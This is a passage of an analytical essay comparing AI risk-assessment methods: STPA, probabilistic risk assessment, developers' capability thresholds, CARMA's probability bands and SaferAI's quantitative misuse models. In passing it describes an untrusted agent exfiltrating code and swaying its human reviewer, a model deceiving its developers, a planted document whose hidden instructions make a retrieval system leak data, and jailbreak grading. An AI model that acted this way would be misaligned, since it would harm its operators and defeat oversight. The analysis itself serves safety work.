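The company is now estimated to lose money about every other year, 900 times as often as in the earlier estimate. Better statistics on forged emails would not have exposed the mistake. Under the nuclear standard's rule on dependence between human errors, an analyst would ask a similar question about two clerks. PRA allows the analyst to draw the tree correctly, but somebody has to find out about the loop first.

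Unlike STPA alone, the corrected estimate can help decide which safeguard to prioritize. If the average fraud costs $40,000, the expected loss is $21,600 a year, and telephone confirmation that stops 95 percent of the frauds would save about $20,500 of it. If a fraudster exploits an outdated temporary account once a century, preventing that would save at most $400 a year. The STPA table lists both problems only as unsafe actions that lead to the same loss.

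### Leveson's objection to failure probabilities

Leveson's 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes safety from reliability. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from its leg sensors as the legs unfolded. The software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still some 40 metres up. The sensors behaved as engineers expected and the software met its requirements, so a fault tree made up of component failures would have missed the accident. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were similar in that the MCAS software worked as specified.

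The argument also holds that multiplying failure rates understates risk when safeguards can fail for a shared reason. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the refrigeration unit was off, the flare was out of service and the gas scrubber was not ready for a release of that size. Multiplying separate failure rates for these safeguards would have given a tiny probability that all three would fail. But the plant had been losing money and cutting costs, and its safeguards had deteriorated together. Leveson also objects that analysts tend to leave out what they can't quantify, such as design errors and management decisions, and then present the total as if it covered the whole system.

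Defenders of PRA can reasonably reply that much of this criticism applies only to PRA done badly. Nuclear analysts have worked on shared causes of failure since the 1970s, and an event tree can include a part that works as designed and still does harm. The payment example gives both sides some support. The first analyst's error was in the structure of the model, not in the method, but it was easy to make, and the result looked as precise as the correct one.

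### Why decisions still need magnitudes

Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the techniques they would adapt to AI, so they don't dispute its value for building scenarios. They reply that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Jackson and colleagues similarly complain that scenarios in the literature on catastrophic AI risk have become quite sophisticated, but most authors have no way of assigning probabilities to them. That makes it difficult to decide which safeguards to build first or where to set a threshold.

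An analyst using STPA can prioritize to some extent. Mylius recommends starting with the losses that matter most and following only the unsafe actions that lead to them. This accounts for severity but not likelihood, and one severe loss may have hundreds of possible causes.

STPA produces requirements, but someone must still decide how well the safeguards have to work, which is a harder problem. If telephone confirmation stops 95 percent of frauds, the wholesaler has to judge whether the remaining 5 percent is tolerable, which depends on how many attempts there are and how much each successful one would cost. A manager who declares the system safe enough has judged the size of the remaining risk, even if nobody records that judgement.

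Mylius defends qualitative judgement for advanced AI because data are sparse and numerical methods can fail for events with no precedent. This is a reasonable argument against precise figures but a weaker one against making any estimate, because experts who can't say whether an event is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 will also struggle to say whether the safeguards against it are adequate. In some cases, experts may have to admit that they can't judge either, for example when the scenario depends on whether a future model would deliberately deceive its developers. STPA would still show which safeguards such a model could defeat together.

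### STPA applied to advanced AI

Mylius's paper, which came out of a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most detailed published example. Mylius considers an AI company that lets a language-model agent of unknown trustworthiness do research on confidential code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this arrangement. Mylius listed 18 hazards, focused on the agent sending confidential data outside the company, and traced four of the resulting unsafe actions to possible causes.

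Some causes were technical. A bug might stop a command from clearing the agent's memory, and the company would not notice if nothing checked the result. Other causes had more to do with people. Staff might detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down because an important project was under way, or because the security team lacked the authority to insist. The agent might also sway the human reviewing its work. Analysts who looked only for faults in the model would probably miss the delayed shutdown. Its failure rate would also be hard to estimate, since the same commercial pressure could weaken several safeguards at once.

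This shows that STPA can produce useful findings about an AI system, but not that it outperforms other methods. Mylius chose the four unsafe actions as illustrations and worked from a published description instead of a real company's system. Mylius also acknowledges that the safety case was never meant to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The earlier work the paper cites consists largely of proposals and of case studies on narrower systems.

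The best evidence on how much effort STPA takes comes from outside AI safety. In a Google pilot that Mylius describes, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is impressive for the effort, but the incidents were judged preventable in hindsight, and one of the two people who reported the result also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

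Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius recommends that companies publish the method they use and try STPA on a single threat. Much of an STPA control diagram can be reused from one model to the next, which helps when models change every few months.

### Capability thresholds as a hazard-based approach

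The leading AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds for their gravest risks. These are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards regardless of the estimated risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists these thresholds first among the features the policies share.

A developer using this approach picks an outcome it fears, works out what a model would need to be able to do to cause it, and tests for that ability. If the model has it, the developer adds safeguards. These steps assess only the hazard, so the developer doesn't have to predict how many people will try to misuse the model or how many will succeed. A rule of this type for the wholesaler would require telephone confirmation for any agent that can change account numbers, whether forged emails arrive every month or never.

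A company can test a model against a capability threshold before release, but the threshold treats unequal risks alike. Two models with the same abilities fall under the same rule even if one has a thousand users and the other a billion, and a model just below the threshold may not be covered at all. Developers also deliberately include only selected kinds of risk, those that could cause large-scale harm to public safety or national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains why in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

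### Developers' frameworks and risk reports

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another concerns the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if the normal rate were a ninefold improvement a year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold.

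None of the numbers in these thresholds is a probability of harm. Likelihood comes in later and is described in words. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. This wording refers to uplift, the increase over the risk without AI, and two developers could read "significantly" very differently. Anthropic warns in the policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and proposes that standards bodies or auditors review the arguments.

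The role of the thresholds has also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put them in place. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. A standard needs thresholds that companies cannot rewrite for themselves, even though frequent revision makes sense in a fast-moving field.

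The same policy introduced Risk Reports, which come closer to assessing risk rather than hazard. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic evaluated catastrophic risks by considering both its models' abilities and its safeguards. The August edition covers events up to July 15. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes it as organised by type of risk, with an overall level for each.

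In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Readers may put very different numbers on such a phrase. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

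Outside review can improve the reasoning behind a conclusion stated in words. METR (2026) examined the part of the February report on automated research, then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's text. But a reviewer can't test "very low" against a numerical limit or easily tell whether the risk has doubled since the previous report.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds by capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 as the current versions. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars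 in damage, but doesn't quantify likelihood. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on probability, but the framework doesn't specify how much additional expected harm would meet the threshold.

OpenAI has since added a Frontier Governance Framework. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares it with the older documents and describes how a safety concern typically moves from thresholds and evaluations through safeguards and internal review to selective disclosure. A company can complete all of these steps without estimating a probability. Its choices also matter beyond the company because legislators use these frameworks as a point of reference (*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

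### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal which names no author, would take the choice of thresholds away from the companies. It calls for a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale and have six months to publish it. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check whether the safeguards matched the hazard levels.

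The proposal is based on two existing classification systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories according to whether an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, across the site, or only close to the material. The category depends largely on how much radioactive material is present. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health define biosafety levels, which run from 1, for work with microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to 4, for work with agents such as the Ebola virus.

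Neither scale needs an accident probability, and regulators have used both for decades. An inspector can measure a quantity of plutonium and get the same answer next year, but a model's measured ability depends on the test, the tools the model can use and how hard the testers try. It can also rise after release if someone builds better tools around the model. An AI hazard scale would therefore need standard tests and agreement on which scores belong to which level, and six months is a short time to produce both.

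The proposal would have agencies test the levels against real incidents. That is practical for cyberattacks, which are frequent, but much less so for weapons of mass destruction. Such a scale also can't show total risk. Fifty models at one level presumably pose more danger than one, but each would have the same label.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has an appendix on principles for grading AI safety risks.

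### How the approaches supply each other

Chemical engineers already combine hazard identification with frequency estimates. For each dangerous deviation that a HAZOP team finds, they estimate to the nearest power of ten how often it would lead to an accident, and use the result to choose a safety integrity level for the equipment. AI developers could similarly use STPA to supply scenarios for a PRA and to show which safeguards depend on each other, and FMEA to identify how individual parts fail. For a wider list of hazards, Jackson and colleagues point to aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which systematically examines an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access.

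Capability tests provide evidence for some of the probabilities in a PRA, such as the chance that an attacker with the model's help completes a given step. An analyst can also use a PRA to rank what STPA has found, or to give a capability threshold a firmer basis by finding the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed a limit. Mylius adds that STPA can identify where a threshold is needed, because some safeguards work only while the model lacks a particular skill.

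A standard could require a systematic search for hazards well before anyone agrees on how to estimate AI risks. Mylius cautions against fixing the details of STPA for AI until analysts have tried it on more threats, but a standard could still require developers to use a recognised method and publish the result. It could then use capability thresholds to decide which models need a full PRA, which would spare developers of weak models the expense. The table's repeatability ratings are judgements based on how the methods work, not results of a trial.

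| Approach | Output | Coverage | Data needed | Repeatability | Use in a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Ranked list of failures | Parts, one failure at a time | List of parts, rough ratings | Moderate, since teams rate differently | Required check of components |
| HAZOP | Deviations, causes and safeguards | Departures from intended operation | Detailed description of the process | Depends heavily on the team | Required design review |
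| STPA | Unsafe actions, causes and safety requirements | Interactions, including people and management | Map of who controls what | Fixed steps, but analysts find different causes | Required search for hazards |
| Capability thresholds and hazard levels | A level and its safeguards | Selected abilities | Test scores | High if tests and cut-offs are fixed | Trigger for safeguards or a full PRA |
| PRA | Likelihood of each amount of harm | Scenarios on the analyst's list | A rate or probability for every step | Low for AI without common rules | Comparison with a risk limit |

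## The PRA for AI framework and its probability bands

PRA for AI is one of the more detailed attempts to set common rules for estimating AI risks. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), an American nonprofit project, released it as a spreadsheet workbook in October 2024 and published a description of the method in April 2025. An assessor who completes the workbook gets a report card with ratings of the system's risks from 0 to 9.

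The assessor first chooses one of 11 protocols, which range from a quick scan to a deep analysis. The assessor then records which version of the system the assessment covers, which safeguards it assumes, and the period for which its probabilities hold, such as one year or five.

CARMA favours breadth over precision because it considers a mediocre answer to the right question often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The assessor therefore considers many dangers, including social ones such as the erosion of trust in institutions, and places each probability in a band, usually one order of magnitude wide.

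### Sorting a system into aspects

In a factory, a PRA often begins with an initiating event such as the failure of a component. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* suggests some initiating events for AI. A hostile user might "jailbreak" a model by prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards. Further training might change the model's behaviour, or its capabilities might increase suddenly.

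The assessor looks for scenarios by working through a fixed classification of the system and its surroundings. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* sets out four categories, which contain 10 groups and 61 individual aspects.

| Category | What it covers | Number of aspects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | 32 | Deductive reasoning, situational awareness, use of software tools |
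| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | 5 | Software and AI engineering, life sciences |
| Affordances | How people set the system up and what it can reach | 6 | Access control, speed and scale, release process |
| Impact domains | Where the harm ends up | 18 | People's bodies, social cohesion, ecosystems |

The assessor imagines each aspect in turn at the highest level plausible for this system, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. CARMA calls this bottleneck analysis. Deeper protocols also consider combinations of aspects, such as knowledge of cybersecurity together with privileged access to a network. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs but the 10 groups form only 45, so working with groups takes much less effort.

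The assessor also has to consider harms from both the system's competence and its incompetence. A system that reasons well might help a criminal invent a new scam, while one that misunderstands cause and effect might give disastrous advice to a nuclear plant's operators. FMEA mostly finds dangers from incompetence, because it starts from failures. CARMA expects competence to cause the larger harms.

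The workbook's designers also drew up nine-level scales to help assessors judge how advanced a system is. At level 3 on the world-modelling scale, a system accurately predicts the direct consequences of its own outputs, which can be tested. At level 8, its model extends into "abstract, transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and it's hard to imagine a test for that. A standard could use the lower levels if it attached a test to each one, but it would have to drop or rewrite the top of the scale.

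### Tracing a pathway in both directions

One of CARMA's examples concerns an AI system that answers queries from a store of documents. The system can add outside documents to the store by itself, so an attacker can plant one that contains hidden instructions. The system processes the document, retrieves it later during a routine query, and follows the instructions, sending sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it.

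That account runs forward from the system to the harm, like an event tree. The assessor can also start with the leaked data and work backwards, as in a fault tree. The leak might have come from the planted document, from a stolen password, or from a setting that lets the system send files to any address. An assessor who had only followed the document might not have noticed the setting, and restricting it would also block the leak through the document.

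Many of the framework's pathways continue well beyond the system. For these, CARMA supplies 26 "propagation operators", named ways that harm can spread or grow. "Correlation" covers many copies of a system making the same mistake, and "entrainment" covers people or institutions coming to depend on it. In one example, a biased diagnostic system disadvantages a group of patients a little at a time. Other hospitals adopt similar models, medical practice adapts to them, and the harm becomes a public health problem.

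The operators are useful prompts, but they have no numbers attached. The arithmetic for one of them, "accrual", is simple. If each use of a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident, a million independent uses give a 63 percent chance of at least one. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much entrainment multiplies harm. CARMA acknowledges that assessors will usually have to estimate the social steps by structured judgement.

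### The severity levels and likelihood bands

Each completed scenario gets one of six severity levels. CARMA derived the levels from numbers of deaths, but they also have criteria for other harms, such as environmental damage and social disruption.

| Severity level | CARMA's name for it | Deaths, at least | Reference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
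| 2 | Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The boundaries are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21 (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55 and so on). Each level is therefore wider than the one below, from a factor of about 20 at level 1 to more than 140 at level 5. CARMA justifies this by saying that AI harms can cascade to quite different scales, which is a reason to widen the levels but not to choose these particular widths.

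At the first three levels, $10 million in damage counts the same as one death. The reference examples for level 4 include both Brexit and the Iraq War. People could reasonably reject either comparison, and two assessors who weighed these harms differently would assign different severities to the same event. A standard would have to specify how to weigh different harms against each other, or rate deaths and financial damage separately.

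The likelihood bands run from LL-0 to LL-8. The next table gives their values and the risk level, from 0 to 9, that the workbook assigns to each combination of likelihood and severity.

| Band | Probability over the period | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
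| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | 1 in a trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scale has no band for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, such as one in a billion. Several of the examples meant to help assessors choose a band are also misplaced. The table lists a straight flush in poker under LL-5 and four of a kind under LL-4, but these should be swapped because the straight flush is rarer. It lists three double sixes in a row under LL-6, but the chance is 1 in 46,656, which belongs two bands lower. These errors are easy to correct, but an assessor who relied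 on the dice example could overstate a probability a hundredfold.

The assessment period also affects the band. An event with a 3 percent chance each year is in LL-7 for a one-year assessment. Over five years, the chance is about 14 percent, which is in LL-8. Results from two companies are comparable only if they cover the same period or are converted to a common one.

### From a planted document to a band

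CARMA gives a simplified formula for breaking the probability of a misuse scenario into parts:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the probability of misuse if the system has the capability. For the planted document, the first term is 1, because the system can already add outside files to its store. The other figures have to be invented, except one taken from a hypothetical test CARMA uses elsewhere, in which attackers get past a safety filter 30 percent of the time.

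Suppose the chance that somebody tries the attack within a year is 0.2. The attempt gets past the filter with probability 0.3. The chance that the stolen data is then valuable enough to cause $10 million in damage, the minimum for severity level 1, is 0.1. The probability of harm given misuse is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the whole calculation is:

1 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006

That is 1 in 167, which is in band LL-6. At severity 1 the risk level is 3.

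The assessor needs only a rough estimate of the chance of an attack, since anything from about 4 to 33 percent would put the result in the same band. But the 30 percent in the filter test is a rate per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If each of ten attempts had an independent 30 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 97 percent of the time. The result would then be 1 × 0.2 × 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.019, which is in LL-7, and the risk level would rise to 4. CARMA tells assessors to account for the number of opportunities, but they can easily forget to do so when they copy a success rate from a test report.

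### What bands gain, and what happens when people combine them

CARMA argues for bands because nobody can justify an exact probability for an event without precedent. A band such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" reflects how little the assessor knows better than a figure such as 0.006, which looks like a measurement. Bands are also quicker to produce than a separate error range for every estimate. CARMA also argues that even a rough probability for a global catastrophe can be enough to justify action, because the potential harm is so large.

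The width of a band is a convention, though, and doesn't depend on the evidence. A probability based on 10,000 trials and one based on a guess both get a band one order of magnitude wide. The assessor must record the quality of the evidence in a log, but someone who sees only the band can't tell how good the evidence was. Fully numerical models avoid this problem by giving each input its own range.

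Multiplying probability bands gives a result with a wider range. Suppose a scenario has three steps, each with a probability in LL-7, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The scenario's probability is 1 in a million if all three are at the bottom of the band and 1 in 1,000 if all three are at the top. It could therefore be in LL-3, LL-4 or LL-5, and at severity 3 the risk level could be 2, 3 or 4.

If the errors in the three steps are unrelated, the extremes are less likely than the middle. If every position within a band is also equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the result falls in LL-4 two times out of three. But one assessor often estimates all three steps, and someone who is optimistic about one step is likely to be optimistic about the others, which makes the extremes more likely.

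Assessors could avoid the problem by using the midpoint of each band only if the standard specified which midpoint to use. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.1 is 0.055, and multiplying three of these gives about 1 in 6,000, which is in LL-5. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.032, which gives about 1 in 32,000, in LL-4. It would be better for the standard to require assessors to multiply the underlying estimates and choose a band only at the end.

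Combining bands causes a different problem. For example, 20 mutually exclusive scenarios might each lead to a disaster at severity 4 and have a probability in LL-5. The probability that one of them happens is then between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50, which is in LL-6 or LL-7. Each scenario has a risk level of 5, but their combined risk level should be 6 or 7.

Bands also restrict where a regulator can set a risk limit. If the limit were 1 in 500, an estimate in LL-6 would not show whether the system met it. The limit would have to be at the edge of a band, and even then two assessors whose estimates differed slightly could place the system on opposite sides of it.

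### What the report card leaves out

The report card gives the highest risk level found in each group of aspects and the highest overall. CARMA uses the maximum so that low scores can't dilute a serious one. But a maximum doesn't show how many serious scenarios there are, so a system with 20 disaster scenarios at level 5 gets the same score as a system with one. The workbook also produces a table that counts scenarios by likelihood and severity, and a log of the reasoning. CARMA wants people to read both with the report card. Together they would show all 20 scenarios, but not their combined probability.

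A second view of the results groups the scenarios under six broad dangers to society, such as economic collapse, the failure of critical infrastructure and the breakdown of government. The assessor decides which danger each scenario belongs to, and CARMA concedes that this relies heavily on judgement.

When a team does the assessment, members make separate estimates and then discuss any large differences. If they still disagree, the highest well-argued estimate goes into the result. This rule guards against complacency, but it makes the result depend on team size. If each assessor is equally likely to be one band too low, correct or one band too high, a single assessor is too high a third of the time. In a team of five, at least one member is too high 87 percent of the time, and only the discussion can prevent that estimate from becoming the team's answer. The mean, which the NRC compares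 with its guidelines, has no built-in tendency to rise as more people take part.

### The known faults of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines likelihood and severity into a single rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Tony Cox described how a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. He found that it can do worse than chance when the more severe events are also less frequent, as most people expect of AI catastrophes. He also objected that ratings are a poor guide to spending on safeguards, and that users have to interpret vague categories for themselves.

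CARMA's matrix avoids much of the vagueness of typical risk matrices because its probability bands have numerical edges and its ten risk levels allow finer distinctions. The Australian government's *Threshold assessment*, a form for officials who plan to use AI, has a more typical matrix, with likelihoods such as "possible" and "almost certain" and overall ratings of low, medium or high. A severe consequence is rated "high" whether it is possible, likely or almost certain.

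The other faults remain. Level 4, for example, includes scenarios with from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths. A scenario with a 9 in 100,000 chance of killing 3 million people (270 expected deaths) would be rated level 4, while one with a 1 in 50 chance of killing 25 people (0.5 expected deaths) would be rated level 5.

Some reversals like this are unavoidable near the edges of wide categories, but others come from the levels CARMA assigned to the cells. A 1 in 3,000 chance of 40 million deaths gets level 6, while a 1 in 3 chance of 5,000 deaths gets level 7. Both are well inside their categories, and the first has eight times as many expected deaths. CARMA can't defend this ranking as extra caution about catastrophes, because the larger catastrophe gets the lower level.

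Cox's point about spending applies too. Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance of 100,000 deaths from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000. The risk level stays at 4, so a company that cared only about its report card would have no reason to pay for the safeguard.

Most of these faults arise when the workbook converts the bands into a risk level. A regulator could keep the advantages of the bands by skipping that step and setting a maximum probability for each severity level, but it would still need a rule for adding up scenarios.

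### Order-of-magnitude bands and jailbreak ratings

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a different type of scale for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how broad its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy. The scale is modeled on CVSS, which the computer security industry uses to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

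Anthropic had published an early draft of its own jailbreak severity framework earlier that year. According to SecurityBrief UK, it has five grades, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and four measures. Three resemble the Forum's criteria, and the fourth is how easily other people could discover the jailbreak.

Like the 1-to-10 ratings in FMEA, severity grades of this kind are ordinal: they only rank jailbreaks, so adding two CJS-2 grades together has no meaning. Each step between probability bands, such as from LL-5 to LL-6, multiplies the probability by ten, so people can multiply an estimate by the number of users or compare it with a limit. Over time, they can also check whether events in a band happen about as often as estimated, which they can't do with a severity grade.

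Ordinal grades are easier to assign quickly. A security team can test what a new jailbreak unlocks on the day someone reports it, and the result is enough to decide what to fix first, even if the team doesn't know how many criminals will try the jailbreak. People may still disagree about the grades. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and reports that the developers listen to outside findings but dispute their severity.

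A jailbreak's grade could become an input to a PRA if somebody recorded how often attackers used jailbreaks of each grade. If attackers had used 1 in 5 jailbreaks of a certain grade within a month of discovery, for example, an assessor would have an evidence-based figure for one step of a pathway, which the grade alone doesn't supply.

### Whether two assessors would agree

No completed assessment made with the workbook appears to be public. The PRA for AI workbook page describes the current version, 0.9.1, as an alpha release and lists a detailed case study among its upcoming updates.

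CARMA also doesn't report testing whether separate assessors reach the same bands. It had experts from other high-risk fields review the framework, and they liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Their review is evidence that the method makes sense to specialists, but not that it gives repeatable results.

PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* warns that subjective probabilities could make assessments inconsistent and that the supplied examples could anchor assessors' thinking. CARMA's own comparison of assessment methods rates PRA high for its coverage of threats to society but low for objectivity.

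A trial would be fairly simple to run. Several teams would separately assess the same model, using the same evidence and covering the same period. The organisers would count how often the teams' bands matched and how often they fell on opposite sides of a proposed limit. They should give some teams the scenarios in advance and let the others find their own, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the teams disagreed about the probabilities or had thought of different dangers.

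## Building a numerical model of a misuse scenario

Bands make probabilities quicker to estimate but harder to combine or compare with a limit. Modellers can instead give every input its own numerical range and calculate with those numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain how to do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, mainly for cases where people use AI to cause harm. They work at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

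The method has six steps. The analyst chooses scenarios, splits each one into factors, and estimates the baseline risk, which is the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI. The analyst then picks risk indicators, asks experts what a given score on those indicators would mean for each factor, and combines the factors by simulation. For cyberattacks, the result is a range for the expected annual damage in dollars.

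### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into factors

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, target and vector (the method of attack). For actors they use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which runs from amateur hackers to the most capable state agencies. Their lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI is likely to make easier.

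They acknowledge that this selection leans towards familiar attacks, but think it may be acceptable for a 12-month forecast because entirely new kinds of attack would probably make up little of the risk in that time. That argument gets weaker the faster AI improves.

The same equation applies to each scenario:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

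Separate figures for actors and attempts let the analyst distinguish AI that attracts new attackers from AI that lets existing ones attack more often. The analyst also splits the probability of success into a probability for each step an attacker has to complete. Each of these assumes that the previous steps have succeeded, so multiplying them gives the overall probability of success.

Attackers can complete some steps in more than one way. Suppose they can get into a network by deceiving an employee, which works with probability 0.375, or through a software flaw, which works with probability 0.2. If they try both and the results are independent, they get in with probability 1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. If trying one route rules out the other, the probability is at most 0.375.

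It's hard to know how finely to split a scenario into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and they show where attackers most often fail. But a broad step, such as whether a state agency would get into a network, lets an expert draw on everything they know about such agencies, while an analyst who lists specific routes will miss some. Murray and colleagues split the scenario until an expert can estimate each step, and they leave out steps that an attacker could do without.

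### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminal groups extort mid-sized manufacturers by halting their production. Without AI, 20 groups each make 5 attempts a year. A group has to get into the company's network, reach the systems that run production, and halt them before anyone intervenes. The probabilities of completing these steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so 1 attempt in 50 succeeds. Each success costs the victim $3 million.

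20 × 5 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) × $3 million = $6 million a year

With AI, more groups take part, each attacks more often, and every step is more likely to work:

30 × 8 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.15) × $3 million = $32.4 million a year

The expected damage is 5.4 times as high, although no single factor has even doubled.

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 24% |
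| Attempts per group | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 28% |
| Getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Reaching the production systems | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 13% |
| Halting production | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Damage per success | $3 million | $3 million | 1 | 0% |

The shares in the last column are calculated with logarithms because the five factors multiply together. The logarithms of the five ratios add up to the logarithm of 5.4, the ratio for total damage, and each factor's share is its part of that sum. Changing one factor at a time would account for less than half of the increase. The extra attempts alone would add $3.6 million, and all five changes made separately would add $12.3 million, but together they add $26.4 million because each change magnifies the others. SaferAI also uses logarithms to attribute the increases in its cyber models.

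The probability of getting in rises by 10 percentage points and the probability of halting production by only 5, but the second change accounts for more than twice as much of the overall increase. A small absolute increase in the chance of success at a step where attackers usually fail can matter more than a larger one at a step they usually pass.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar equation but subtracts the baseline from the result with AI. In this example, the difference is $26.4 million. A ratio shows how much AI helps a particular kind of attacker, but only differences can be added across scenarios. If another type of attack already cost $600 million a year, a 10 percent rise would add $60 million, more than twice the amount added by the 5.4-fold rise in the example. The difference also makes it easier to account for safeguards. If a developer's safeguards halved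 the added damage to $13.2 million, the total including the baseline would be $19.2 million.

### From single figures to a simulation

The figures with AI come from the risk indicators. For each factor, Murray and colleagues choose about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and have experts estimate the factor's value if AI could solve tasks up to each level. An expert might put the chance of halting production at 0.11 for AI that solves only the easiest task and at 0.15 for AI that solves tasks up to the third. The analyst can then use any new model's benchmark score to look up the factor's value.

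The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The analyst fits a curve to these answers. For probabilities it is a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of actors it is a related curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean depends on its peak and its two ends:

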